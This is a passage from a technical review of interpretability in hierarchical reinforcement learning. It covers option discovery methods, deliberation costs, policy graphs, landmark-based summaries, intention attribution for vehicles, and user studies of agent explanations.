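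Even a correct condition may not be the agent's reason for acting. "Moving left requires that no skull be on the left" is a fact about the game, and it would be true even if the agent jumped there out of habit. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent makes sound decisions based on its model of the game, but they deliberately take no position on how it makes them. In the work of Konidaris and colleagues, the agent uses the constructed symbols to choose its options, so a plan written in them faithfully describes that choice, though someone still has to work out what a symbol such as "symbol28" means.

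## Options that agents discover for themselves

Konidaris and colleagues built symbols from skills that a designer had supplied. An agent can also construct the skills from its own experience, a process called option discovery. In most methods, the agent first chooses an objective for each option, usually a reward specific to that option and separate from the task reward, and then trains a policy to pursue it.

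A trace of discovered options still shows accurately which one was running, but the options have numbers instead of names. To learn what "option 3" does, a person has to watch it run and guess, and the likely accuracy of the guess depends on the objective that produced the option.

### Bottleneck states

A bottleneck is a small set of states that an agent must pass through to reach a larger region, such as a doorway between two rooms. To find bottlenecks, an agent can treat its environment as a graph, with a node for each state and an edge wherever one action leads from one state to another. One common score for a state $v$ is its betweenness:

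$$b(v) = \sum_{s \neq t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. The agent picks high-scoring states as subgoals and trains one option for each, with a reward for reaching the subgoal. The option stops when it reaches that state.

In the grid with the key, the door and the exit, every path from a state without the key to a state with it includes picking up the key, and every path to the far side goes through the door. Both steps score highly, so the agent could discover "fetch the key" and "go through the door" without a designer specifying them. Another method looks for the fewest edges whose removal would separate the start from the goal. It would find only the door, because one move leads through the door but three moves lead into the key's cell.

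Options of this kind are the easiest to name because each ends at a place or event that a person can point to. But Klissarov and colleagues note that most methods for discovering them have to build the graph explicitly, which is impractical when states are camera images, and that some require the agent to solve the task several times before discovery can begin.

### Slow directions of the state graph

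Spectral methods use the same graph but look for large-scale patterns in it. An agent moving at random soon visits most of a room, but it may take far longer to reach the next one. The graph Laplacian is a matrix that captures such differences. In its simplest form it is $L = D - A$, where $A$ records which states are connected and $D$ records how many connections each state has.

Each eigenvector $e$ of this matrix assigns a number to every state. In the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues above zero, the numbers change gradually across the environment, along the directions in which random movement is slowest. An option called an eigenoption follows one of these directions by earning a reward for each increase:

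$$r(s, s') = e(s') - e(s)$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the number at the end of the route minus the number at the start, so the option heads for a state where the number is highest.

If the door in the grid is already open, the slowest direction runs from one side of the wall to the other. An option that follows this direction from the left goes through the door and continues to one of the two far corners on the right, one of which contains the exit. An observer who saw the agent stop at the exit would probably name the option "go to the exit", although the exit played no part in creating it.

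Eigenoptions help an agent explore because they carry it across regions that it would rarely cross by chance. Researchers have approximated the eigenvectors with neural networks and used them in Atari games and 3D navigation. These options serve only to take the agent far, though to a person they look like long, purposeful journeys.

### Skills that are easy to tell apart

Another family of methods aims for variety. The agent draws a skill number $z$ at random and follows that skill for a while. The objective is the mutual information between the skill and the states it visits:

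$$I(S; Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula therefore measures how much less uncertain an observer is about which skill is running after seeing a state. The agent can't compute this exactly, so it trains a second network, the discriminator $q(z \mid s)$, to guess the skill from the state. In a method called Diversity Is All You Need, each skill then earns the reward

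$$r^z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill. With four equally likely skills, a state that identifies the skill with certainty earns $\log 4$, or about 1.39, and a state that leaves the discriminator guessing earns 0. The skills and the discriminator train together, and the skills move apart.

Some of the resulting skills are easy to understand. With a related method, which also rewards skills for having predictable effects, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run in a different direction with each skill.

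However, the objective requires only that the skills differ. In the grid, four skills that walk to four neighbouring cells and stay there would eventually earn close to the maximum on every step. Skills that fetched the key or reached the exit could not earn more. If all four skills began by fetching the key, holding it would not help identify which skill was running, so the objective would not reward it. But if one skill broke a vase and the others left it intact, the broken vase would identify that skill in every later state.

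Klissarov and colleagues report that such skills tend to cover only a small area, and later methods reward larger or harder changes to counter this. Most of these skills also run for a fixed number of steps, so the end of one in a trace is not evidence that the agent achieved anything.

### Learning options from the task's own reward

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, dispensed with private rewards. The designer chooses only the number of options, and everything else learns from the reward for the task. Training makes an option more likely to take actions that lead to high returns. It adjusts the probability of stopping, $\beta$, in each state $s'$ that the agent reaches while option $o$ is running:

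$$\Delta \beta(s') \propto -\big[\,q_\mu(s', o) - v_\mu(s')\,\big]$$

If continuing the option is worth less than choosing again, the bracket is negative and the option becomes more likely to stop. This is a gradual, learned version of the interruption rule that Sutton and colleagues analysed.

Bacon and colleagues tested the method in the grid of four rooms. After 1,000 runs they moved the goal, and the agent recovered faster than two agents without options. A map of the stopping probabilities showed that options tended to end near doorways, though nobody had marked the doorways as subgoals.

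Klissarov and colleagues cite this as a case of interpretability emerging naturally. The map is suggestive, but it shows only where options end, not what each one is for. The goal was also in a doorway for the first 1,000 runs, which may have contributed to the pattern.

### Managers that set goals

In a manager-worker system, a manager network outputs a goal every few steps, and a worker network earns a private reward for getting closer to it. The manager learns from the task's reward. The goal is often a vector $g_t$ that describes a desired change in the state, with a reward such as

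$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

This penalises the worker for the remaining distance to the target. If the state is the agent's position, a goal of (3, 0) means "three units to the right", and a person can draw it as an arrow on a map.

Many systems set goals in a learned representation whose individual numbers mean nothing to a reader. A system called Director uses a learned model of the world to turn each goal into an image, so a person can see the goal the manager set. The image does not show why the manager chose that goal, and the worker may still fail to reach the goal.

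### Options that collapse

Options trained only on the task's reward tend to disappear. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally, so return alone provides no incentive for options to last.

The stopping rule makes this worse. If the high-level policy always chooses the best option, $v_\mu(s')$ is the value of that option, and $q_\mu(s', o)$ can equal it but never exceed it. The bracket is therefore never positive, so training can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. The opposite failure also occurs, when one option runs for the whole task. In both cases the trace is useless to an observer, because its label changes at almost every step or never changes.

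The usual remedy is a deliberation cost, $\eta$. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) charges the agent for switching options and subtracts the charge from its reward. The stopping rule becomes

$$\Delta \beta(s') \propto -\big[\,q_\mu(s', o) - v_\mu(s') + \eta\,\big]$$

Now an option becomes less likely to stop as long as its value is within $\eta$ of the value of choosing again.

Whether training favours switching depends on the size of the penalty for switching. In the earlier example where someone opens the door while the agent is on its way to the key, going straight to the door is worth 0.15 more than fetching the key first. Training therefore favours switching if the penalty is 0.1, but continuing to the key if it is 0.2. In the second case, an observer might wrongly conclude that the agent values keys.

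Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, measured these effects in the four rooms. They trained each type of agent ten times with four options.

| Cost of stopping an option | Steps per option | Switches per run | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 7.4 | 26.6 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 30.2 |
| Falls as the option gets longer | 27.3 | 1.0 | 68.7 |
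| Depends on the value of the alternatives | 3.0 | 5.0 | 19.1 |

Without a penalty, options lasted about a step and a half. When an option stopped, the agent immediately chose the same one again more than half the time. The third method produced the long options an observer might hope for, but the agent took more than twice as long to reach the goal.

The last row is the researchers' own method, which makes an option expensive to abandon only if it is clearly better than the next best:

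$$C(s, o) = \max\Big\{0,\; q(s, o) - \max_{o' \neq o} q(s, o')\Big\}$$

The agent learns to predict this gap. It cannot learn the cost that gives the highest total, because any cost lowers the total and the best choice would be zero. In a second task, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, the goal moved halfway through training. In the next ten runs, agents with the new cost succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed cost.

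The new method is better for the agent, but three steps is still very short for a description of behaviour. Ammoura and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the options have distinct meanings. The table also shows that an option's length depends heavily on how the designer sets the cost, so a long stretch under one label is weak evidence of a long-term intention.

A remedy more useful to an observer is to train each option to end in as few different states as possible, which makes its ending predictable however long it runs.

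### Why hierarchies improve performance

If hierarchical agents did better because they planned in large steps, their options would be a natural place to look for the plan. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of explanation with a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk through a maze or push blocks out of the way. Hierarchical agents did well on tasks where ordinary agents made almost no progress.

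The researchers considered whether large, meaningful actions make it easier to learn from experience or lead the robot to more useful experience. To separate these two possible benefits, they trained a hierarchical agent alongside an ordinary "shadow" agent, which had no subgoals or options but took 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's runs. If hierarchy mainly made learning easier, the shadow agent should have fallen behind.

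The agent with the borrowed data performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the other, provided that it learned from rewards summed over several steps. An ordinary agent with the same summed rewards but without the borrowed data made almost no progress. The hierarchy therefore helped mainly by improving exploration.

Nachum and colleagues then obtained most of that benefit without a hierarchy. They trained five ordinary agents on the same task and, while collecting data, put a randomly chosen one in control for several steps at a time. This method matched the hierarchical agent on all but one task. The study covered only a few designs, all with options or goals of fixed length, and it did not test whether skills transfer to new tasks.

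Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, reached a similar conclusion in NetHack, a dungeon game that typically takes a human 10,000 to 100,000 turns to win. They supplied five rewards: for revealing new parts of the map, going back up a level, improving armour, eating and gaining experience. A controller chooses a weight for each reward and how long to keep those weights, from 1 to 128 steps, and a lower-level policy acts to maximise the weighted sum. The researchers chose the rewards, so the agent discovers only how to combine them.

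After 40 billion steps, this agent had explored more of the dungeon than the alternatives. It found one hard-to-reach branch about twice as often as the next best agent. It learned more slowly at first and took the lead only after about 5 billion steps, although advocates often claim that hierarchy reduces the data an agent needs.

The researchers varied the controller's discount factor to test whether its long-term reasoning explained the result. A factor of 0.99 gives weight to roughly the next 100 steps, and 0.9995 to roughly the next 2,000. An ordinary agent improved as its factor rose to 0.9995, so distant rewards matter in NetHack. But changing the controller's factor made little difference. Even with its controller's factor close to 0.99, the hierarchical agent beat an ordinary agent with a factor of 0.9995.

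This is good evidence that the advantage did not come from a far-sighted controller. It does not show that the whole agent was short-sighted, because the lower-level policy kept a discount factor of 0.999 throughout. The evidence that exploration explains the advantage is also less direct than in the robot study. Matthews and colleagues infer it partly because adding rewards generally raised the score of the agent that could combine them, but lowered the score of an agent that could pursue only one at a time.

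These results give us less reason to infer from a hierarchy's success that it contains a readable plan. A record of which of the five robot agents was in control would divide the data into neat segments, but every switch was made at random. The NetHack controller's weights are more informative because they show what the lower-level policy is currently pursuing. But if the controller favours going up a level and then favours exploring, it may be planning to find a branch it missed, or it may be responding to each situation as it arises. The sequence of weights is the same in both cases.

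### When discovery repays its cost

In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues describe a trade-off between performance, data and computation. Hierarchical agents typically give up some performance to learn from less data. Discovering the hierarchy takes extra computation, and sometimes extra data, before it brings any benefit. They say a common pitfall is that discovering a hierarchy can take more resources than solving the task without one.

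The investment therefore makes most sense when the agent will reuse its options. If discovery costs $C$, and learning a new task costs $c_{\text{flat}}$ without the options and $c_{\text{options}}$ with them, discovery pays for itself after more than

$$N = \frac{C}{c_{\text{flat}} - c_{\text{options}}}$$

tasks. Suppose discovering the options in the grid takes 10,000 steps and reduces the cost of learning each new exit position from 3,000 steps to 1,000. The agent breaks even after five positions. If the exit never moves, discovery is a waste.

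Reuse also depends on the kind of option. Bottlenecks depend on the environment's layout, not the reward's location, so "go through the door" remains useful no matter where on the far side the exit is. Skills that the agent learned to distinguish by particular states may be useless in parts of the environment it has not seen.

An agent can discover options with less work by starting from existing data or models. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) divides recorded observations into skills, organizes the skills with a grammar, and then trains a policy for each one by imitation. Pretrained sequence models are another possible starting point, since they may already contain abstract actions.

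Finding the best set of options is rarely realistic. Even in a fully known environment, choosing a limited number of options to minimise planning time is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case efficiently.

### Rewarding readability

None of the objectives above includes a term for whether people understand the options an agent discovers. Researchers tend to judge these options by indirect measures, such as the map of stopping points in the four rooms or the counts of steps and switches. They also use a discriminator's accuracy, but the discriminator may tell skills apart by details that no person would notice.

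Some designers build readability into the objectives instead. Saulières describes hierarchical agents whose subgoals are phrases in human language, including one that also splits its expected reward into parts to explain individual decisions. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) presents NEXUS, which gives each skill its own reward, defined in terms of objects and separate from the task reward. This is meant to keep the skills distinct in meaning. In the grid, if a skill called "fetch the key" were also rewarded for reaching the exit, it could learn to continue to the exit, and its name would no longer describe it.

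A private reward also lets researchers measure how often a skill achieves the goal it is named for. This tests the label's accuracy, not a reader's understanding. A private reward can reduce performance, as it did for the simulated robot that ran at full speed to each point and overshot.

NEXUS chooses a skill at every step, as the cooking agent's manager did, so knowing the name of the current skill doesn't help predict how long the agent will pursue it.

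## Summarising a finished policy for people

The options, operators and subgoals described so far help an agent choose its actions, so a record of them partly shows how the agent works. Many trained agents have no such parts, only a single network that maps each state to an action. Anyone who wants to describe such an agent in larger units has to fit the description to its behaviour.

Summarising a finished policy works on almost any agent and requires no retraining, but a summary can fit the agent's behaviour well without matching anything inside the agent.

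### Turning a policy into a graph

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) condenses a policy into an Abstracted Policy Graph. Each node is a group of states in which the agent behaves similarly. Each arrow gives the probability that the agent's next action takes it from one group to another. Saulières lists the paper among nine works that use a graph as a readable stand-in for an opaque policy.

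The method needs the policy, a value function and a set of recorded transitions, all of which are usually left over from training. It also needs a description of each state in yes-or-no features. It then builds the graph in five steps:

1. It discards any recorded transition in which the agent did something the finished policy would not do.
2. It sorts the remaining states into groups by the action the policy takes.
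3. It measures how much each feature matters within each group.
4. It finds the group with the most important feature, splits that group by the feature, and repeats until no feature's importance exceeds a chosen threshold.
5. It counts how often the transitions from each group lead to each other group.

The importance of a feature $f$ depends on how much the value of a state changes with it:

$$I_f = (\bar{v}_0 - \bar{v}_1)\sqrt{p_0\, p_1}$$

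Here $\bar{v}_0$ and $\bar{v}_1$ are the average values of the group's states in which the feature is false and true, respectively, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of those states in the group. Splitting depends only on the absolute value of $I_f$.

The 15-move log from the start of the report shows how this works. Suppose the features are "has the key" and "beyond the wall". The agent moves right seven times. Before those moves, the average value is 0.46 in the five states left of the wall and 0.81 in the two beyond it, so the wall has an importance of about 0.16. The key's importance is 0.14. The method therefore splits the group by the wall first, and then splits the states on the left by the key. After it has treated the downward moves in the same way, the graph has six nodes and an end:

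| Node | Moves in the log | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Up, no key | 1, 2, 4, 5 | Up again (1/2) or right without the key (1/2) |
| Right, no key | 3, 6 | Up (1/2) or right with the key (1/2) |
| Right, with the key | 7, 9, 11 | Down with the key (2/3) or right beyond the wall (1/3) |
| Down, with the key | 8, 10 | Right with the key |
| Right, beyond the wall | 12, 14 | Down beyond the wall |
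| Down, beyond the wall | 13, 15 | Right beyond the wall (1/2) or the exit (1/2) |

In the log, "right" looked the same before and after the agent picked up the key. The graph separates the two cases, and a reader can see that the agent never goes beyond the wall without the key.

The probabilities are less reliable. In the graph, the next node depends only on the current one, so every move right without the key has a 1 in 2 chance of reaching the key. In the log, the first such move never reaches it and the second always does. Adding the agent's column as a feature would fix this but would also add nodes.

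Topin and Veloso tested the method on a simulated production task. The agent has to make a particular item, which requires other items, and those may require others. Making an item usually uses up its ingredients. With $m$ possible items there are $2^m$ states, and varying $m$ gave problems with between 32 and about 1.07 billion states. The number of nodes grew more slowly than $m$.

The reduction is impressive, but the task suits the method. The researchers generated problems that take about $2m$ actions to solve, and they conclude that the size of the graph depends more on the number of actions than on the number of states. An agent that has to respond differently in many situations would presumably need a much larger graph. The method also needs a lot of data. The researchers supplied transitions from half of all states in which the task was unfinished, or about 268 million for the largest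 problem. The running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions and the square of the number of features.

In problems with 15 items, the graph also correctly identified which features affect the agent's behaviour in a given state over 93% of the time with data from 10% of the states, and 98.7% of the time with data from 80%. Its predictions of later actions were consistently right when outcomes were deterministic. When outcomes were random, accuracy fell steadily the further ahead the graph predicted.

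### Landmarks that every run must pass

A reader may want something shorter than a graph. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020), in *TLdR*, summarise a policy by the conditions that its successful runs cannot avoid. A landmark of a task is a condition that every successful run must satisfy at some point. A policy landmark is a condition that every successful run of one particular policy satisfies. If $\pi$ starts in state $s_0$ and $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of goal states, then a fact $f$ is a policy landmark when

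$$\text{for every run } (s_0, s_1, \dots, s_k) \text{ of } \pi \text{ with } s_k \in \mathcal{G}, \quad f \in s_j \text{ for some } j$$

Every landmark of the task is also a policy landmark, but the reverse is not true. In the researchers' example of a traveller catching a flight, "in a taxi" is a landmark for a policy that always takes a taxi, but not for the task if the traveller could get to the airport another way.

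Chance can produce too many possible runs to check one by one. TLdR therefore converts the policy into an ordinary planning problem without chance, and applies a standard program for finding landmarks. For each state $s$ that the policy can reach, the new problem has one operator $a_s$:

$$P(a_s) = s, \qquad E^+(a_s) = \Big(\bigcup_{s'} s'\Big) \setminus s, \qquad E^-(a_s) = \emptyset$$

The union covers every state $s'$ that might follow $s$ under the policy. The operator requires every fact that is true in $s$ and adds every fact that the policy's action might make true, but it never makes a fact false. The program then searches for facts that every plan needs as a precondition.

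Any fact the program reports must be a policy landmark. The operators for the states in any real run, applied in the same order, form a valid plan for the converted problem. Facts only accumulate there, so everything true at a given point in the real run is also true in the converted problem, and each operator can be applied in turn. If a fact never became true during the run, this plan would not need it as a precondition, and the program would not have reported it.

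To apply this to the grid, suppose that chance decides with equal odds whenever two moves are equally short, so that any of the 540 shortest runs can occur. The facts are the agent's cell, "has the key", "door open" and "at the exit". The landmarks follow by working backwards:

- Only operators for states beyond the wall can add "at the exit", and the door is open in all of those states. Every plan therefore needs "door open".
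- Only the operator for the cell in front of the door can add "door open", and it requires "has the key".

The summary is therefore "has the key, then door open, then at the exit". TLdR would also report the cells on either side of the door.

It would miss the key's cell, even though every run passes through that cell. In the converted problem, an agent that has been in the cell below the key still counts as being there after it picks up the key, so a plan can continue from the cell below instead of from the key's cell. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a larger conversion, with an operator for each possible transition, that finds every landmark, but they used the smaller one in their experiments.

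If the agent always took the route in the log, every cell on that route would be a policy landmark, and the summary would be as long as the log. For tasks with little randomness, the researchers recommend showing only the task's landmarks at first and adding policy landmarks if the user wants more detail.

The length of the summaries was measured on standard planning problems, five of each type except the last, which had four. The counts are averages and leave out facts that are true at the start or are part of the goal.

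| Type of problem | Task landmarks | Policy landmarks | States the policy can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding Blocksworld | 5.2 | 8.8 | 104.8 |
| Elevator | 4 | 7 | 13.2 |
| Tireworld | 0.8 | 1.8 | 13.6 |
| Triangle Tireworld | 0 | 6.25 | 3,973 |

Policy landmarks were most useful in Triangle Tireworld, where the task alone had no landmarks. In Exploding Blocksworld, a block may explode when the agent puts it down, and nothing can then go on it. For one problem with ten blocks and 362 reachable states, the summary showed the order in which the policy would achieve the parts of its goal.

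TLdR requires more knowledge than an Abstracted Policy Graph does. Someone has to supply named facts and a model of what each action can do, and these may not exist for an agent that learned by trial and error.

### Naming an agent's intentions

A landmark is something the agent passes through, but not necessarily something it is trying to achieve. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) added a layer of purposes to a policy graph in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*. They used recordings of 830 street scenes from a vehicle, each about 20 seconds long, and described every moment by eleven features, such as speed and whether a pedestrian was ahead.

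The researchers then wrote a list of "desires". Each consists of a set of states and the actions that fulfil it in those states. For example, the vehicle fulfils the desire to let a pedestrian cross if it brakes or stops when there is a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead. Some desires are unsafe, such as ignoring a stop sign. The intention value $I_d(s)$ is the probability, according to the graph, that the vehicle will go on to fulfil desire $d$ from state $s$.

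If this value exceeds a threshold, set at 0.5, the method attributes the intention to the vehicle. Coverage measures how often the method can attribute an intention, and reliability measures the probability that the vehicle then fulfils it. A higher threshold improves reliability but reduces coverage.

| Desire | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Any on the list | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any unsafe one | 6.2% | 85.9% |
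| Stop for pedestrians at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

The method computes both figures from a graph of the same recordings, so they don't show how well it would predict new journeys. Reliability also cannot fall below 50%, because the method attributes an intention only when, according to the graph, it has at least a 50% chance of being fulfilled.

The word "intention" also overstates what the value measures, which is only a probability. In the grid, the vase from the earlier examples stands on some of the shortest routes from the key to the door. An agent that chooses at random between equally short routes will break it half the time. If someone listed "break the vase" as a desire, its intention value would be 0.5 once the agent had the key, even though the agent is indifferent to the vase.

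The method can give a poor explanation when the vehicle's purpose is missing from the list of desires. In one scene, another car cut in without signalling, and the vehicle braked almost to a halt. The method's explanation was that braking served a change to the left lane, because it had a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. Montese and colleagues recognise that the vehicle was probably avoiding a collision, which was not on the list. Readers can at least tell from a value as small as 0.008 that the explanation is weak.

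The descriptions also depend on accurate data. In the same scene, the graph showed the intention to change lanes too late because the map left out part of a lane divider. The recordings did not include the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers assumed that every light was red. In some of the cases where the vehicle "failed" to stop, the light was probably green.

### What an agent's choices reveal about the world

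These methods describe what an agent does, but under certain conditions its choices also contain information about how its environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can set an agent enough multi-step goals can recover a model of the environment from its decisions alone.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent observes them fully, and the probabilities of transitions don't change over time.
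- The agent can get from any state to any other, and it has at least two actions.
- The agent accepts goals made up of a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal with up to $n$ subgoals, its probability of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible.

If $\hat{P}$ is the recovered probability of a transition and $P$ is the true one, then

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

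The method gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose a handle sometimes opens a gate. With its first action, the agent must commit either to the handle working at most 70 times in the next 100 pulls or to it working more than 70 times, and it succeeds if it chose correctly. A competent agent picks the more likely option. As the number in the goal rises from 70 to 75, 80 and 85, the point at which the agent switches its choice indicates how often the handle works.

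If the handle works 80% of the time and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.06. For goals with up to 11 subgoals, the bound is 0.19. The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at one-step goals even if its choices contain no information about the probabilities.

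They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption about competence. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts for competent agents.

The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, not that the agent uses one when it plans. It also doesn't guarantee that the reconstructed model is accurate about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the estimate recovered from a perfect agent pursuing goals made up of 101 subgoals could still be off by more than 0.004, over four times the probability itself.

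The theorem does not apply to the agent in the grid with the key, because that agent has only one goal and cannot lock the door again, so it cannot return to earlier states. This fits the earlier result from Bellot and colleagues that observing an agent in one setting may not determine what it would do in another. Richens and colleagues can infer more because they test the agent on many goals instead of observing it pursue one.

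### Testing summaries on people

Researchers who build summaries from subgoals assume that people also think in subgoals. Sreedharan and colleagues call this well known in psychology, and cite research ranging from Simon and Newell's 1971 work on human problem solving to a 2016 model of how people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs.

They then tested whether people would choose landmarks as subgoals. They recruited 60 people online and gave half a travel problem and half a parcel delivery problem. Each person saw a diagram of the policy and chose four facts from a list of 13 to include in a summary. Six of the facts were landmarks in the travel problem, and five in the delivery problem.

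The researchers excluded people who answered factual questions about the policy incorrectly, which left 41 participants and 164 choices. Of these choices, 125 (76.2%) were landmarks. Random choices would have been landmarks about 46% of the time in the travel problem and 38% in the delivery problem, and the preference for landmarks was statistically significant in both.

This is good evidence that people find landmarks suitable for a summary. The diagram may partly explain the result, because a point that all paths cross is easy to spot in it. The study did not test whether a summary made of landmarks helps anyone predict the policy.

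*Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020) compared explanations at different levels of detail. Participants imagined that they were trapped in an office building after an earthquake, with a robot to guide them out. The robot's plan could seem strange because it knew about damage they were unaware of. It could cover several related changes with one explanation, such as "the power is out", or describe each change separately. After each explanation, participants chose the next action in the plan and wrote down what they thought the robot intended. The researchers also inserted some random actions for participants to question.

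The study recruited 68 people and kept 54 responses across ten scenarios. It compared hierarchical explanations with two existing methods, one that spreads explanations over the course of the plan and one that puts them in an order designed to be easy to follow.

| | Hierarchical | Spread over the plan | Ordered sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.4% | 86.6% | 77.5% |
| Actions people questioned (3 were actually questionable) | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
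| Explanations per scenario | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

Participants who received hierarchical explanations also reported the lowest mental demand and time pressure, but the robot gave them less than half as many explanations, so the benefit may have come as much from the smaller number as from the hierarchy. The 94.4% accuracy figure is hard to interpret because the researchers describe it as their method matching 51 of 54 human responses, which suggests that it measures agreement with people's preferences more than success at predicting the robot. The number of questioned actions is a better sign of understanding, although an average close to three doesn't prove that people questioned the right three.

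In a larger experiment, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested separately whether people could predict an agent's decisions and whether they could describe how it made them. The 124 participants, who had no training in AI, studied an agent in a simple strategy game. One of four groups saw only the game. The other three also saw images highlighting what influenced the agent, bars showing how much reward of each type it expected from each action, or both. At 14 points in the game, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, before seeing any explanation of that decision. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

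People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. The reward bars also revealed a flaw in the agent, which expected penalties for attacking its own side even when it had no need to. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

However, no group got better at predicting the agent's actions over the course of the game. When the agent did something counterintuitive, no group did better than guessing. At three of the 14 points, the people with the most information made the worst predictions and those who saw only the game made the best. Some participants tried to use everything they had seen, while people without explanations succeeded with a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined.

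A person can therefore give a better account of an agent without predicting it any better. People can also rate an explanation as easy or satisfying when it doesn't help them predict the agent. In the Ms. Pacman study by Towers and colleagues, how well people thought they understood an explanation was unrelated to how often they were right.

People can do better when the question is what an agent prioritises. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents with different priorities to drive on a highway and to play Pacman. One driver, for instance, cared most about speed, and another about staying in the right-hand lane. Participants had to identify these priorities from selected states, with or without reward bars. For some participants the states were simply ones the agent often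 met. For others, a method called HIGHLIGHTS selected the states in which the agent's choice mattered most. In the highway game, it measured this as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The reward bars helped in both games and had the larger effect. HIGHLIGHTS helped in Pacman, and it added most to the bars when an agent's preferences differed only slightly. The bars have an advantage over most summaries of a finished policy because they show the separate values that the agent adds up to choose its actions. However, the designer must split the reward before training.

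### Explaining a move by its current subgoal

Reward bars explain one move at a time, which can leave the move's purpose unclear. *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations* (Rietz, Magg and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car at a junction. Which pedestrians the car should watch depends on where it is about to turn, so an explanation of its current action is ambiguous to someone who doesn't know the direction. The problem is worst when several policies are equally good.

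They show the current subgoal next to the bars. A high-level controller chooses a subgoal, and a low-level controller chooses moves by adding up separate values for navigation and for avoiding obstacles. In the grid, bars that favour moving right could mean that the agent is going to the key or to the door. With "current subgoal: the key" beside them, a reader knows which. This does not work on a finished policy without such a hierarchy. Rietz and colleagues relied on their own judgement of the explanations and did not measure whether other people understood them better.

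Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, replace expected rewards with something easier to grasp, the probability of success. Their agent steers a spaceship through a grid of 100 cells. It has to leave an area surrounded by black holes, collect a shield and then enter a wormhole. For each of these three subtasks, the method counts how often the agent made a particular move in a particular cell during training, and how often it did so on the way to success:

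$$P_s(s,a) = \frac{\text{times the agent took } a \text{ in } s \text{ during successful attempts}}{\text{times the agent took } a \text{ in } s \text{ in total}}$$

The agent can then explain that it moved down because moving down gave it a better chance of escaping the black holes. That chance is calculated from counts that include early mistakes and random exploration, so a move that succeeded 40% of the time in training may almost always succeed under the finished policy. A user would probably mistake the training figure for a forecast.

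### Rare behaviour and hidden processes

A summary has to be short, and most ways of shortening one leave out rare behaviour. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, there is a 61% chance that it won't appear in 500 recorded runs. If it does appear, it becomes a faint arrow in a policy graph that a reader may overlook or a designer may remove to tidy the graph.

Landmarks are stricter still, because they leave out anything that does not happen in every successful run. The agent that chooses its route at random breaks the vase half the time, but "vase broken" would not appear in its summary. Landmarks also describe only successful runs, so in Exploding Blocksworld they show how a policy succeeds but not how often a block explodes and ruins the task.

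The Pacman results suggest that selecting important states instead of common ones helps, but HIGHLIGHTS measures importance by the agent's own values. If the reward doesn't depend on the vase, the agent values walking over it as much as going round it, and nothing about the vase would make HIGHLIGHTS select that state. An Abstracted Policy Graph has the same limitation because it splits groups by value. States with a broken vase and states with an intact one would share a node, as they do in the groupings that are safe for planning.

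An overseer who knows what to look for can do better. Stopping for pedestrians at a crosswalk accounted for only 1% of the vehicle's behaviour, but Montese and colleagues had listed it as a desire. The graph therefore showed that the vehicle did not slow down in 16.4% of those cases, and a person could check the recordings to find out why. This works only for events someone has thought of, and the emergency braking was not one of them.

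Even a summary that covered every run would not show how the agent chooses its actions. Sreedharan and colleagues unintentionally demonstrate this by showing how to rearrange any policy into a task tree like those in MAXQ, with one subtask for each landmark. The tree takes exactly the same actions as the original policy, so it performs equally well. An agent with no subgoals can therefore have a perfectly accurate description in terms of subgoals.

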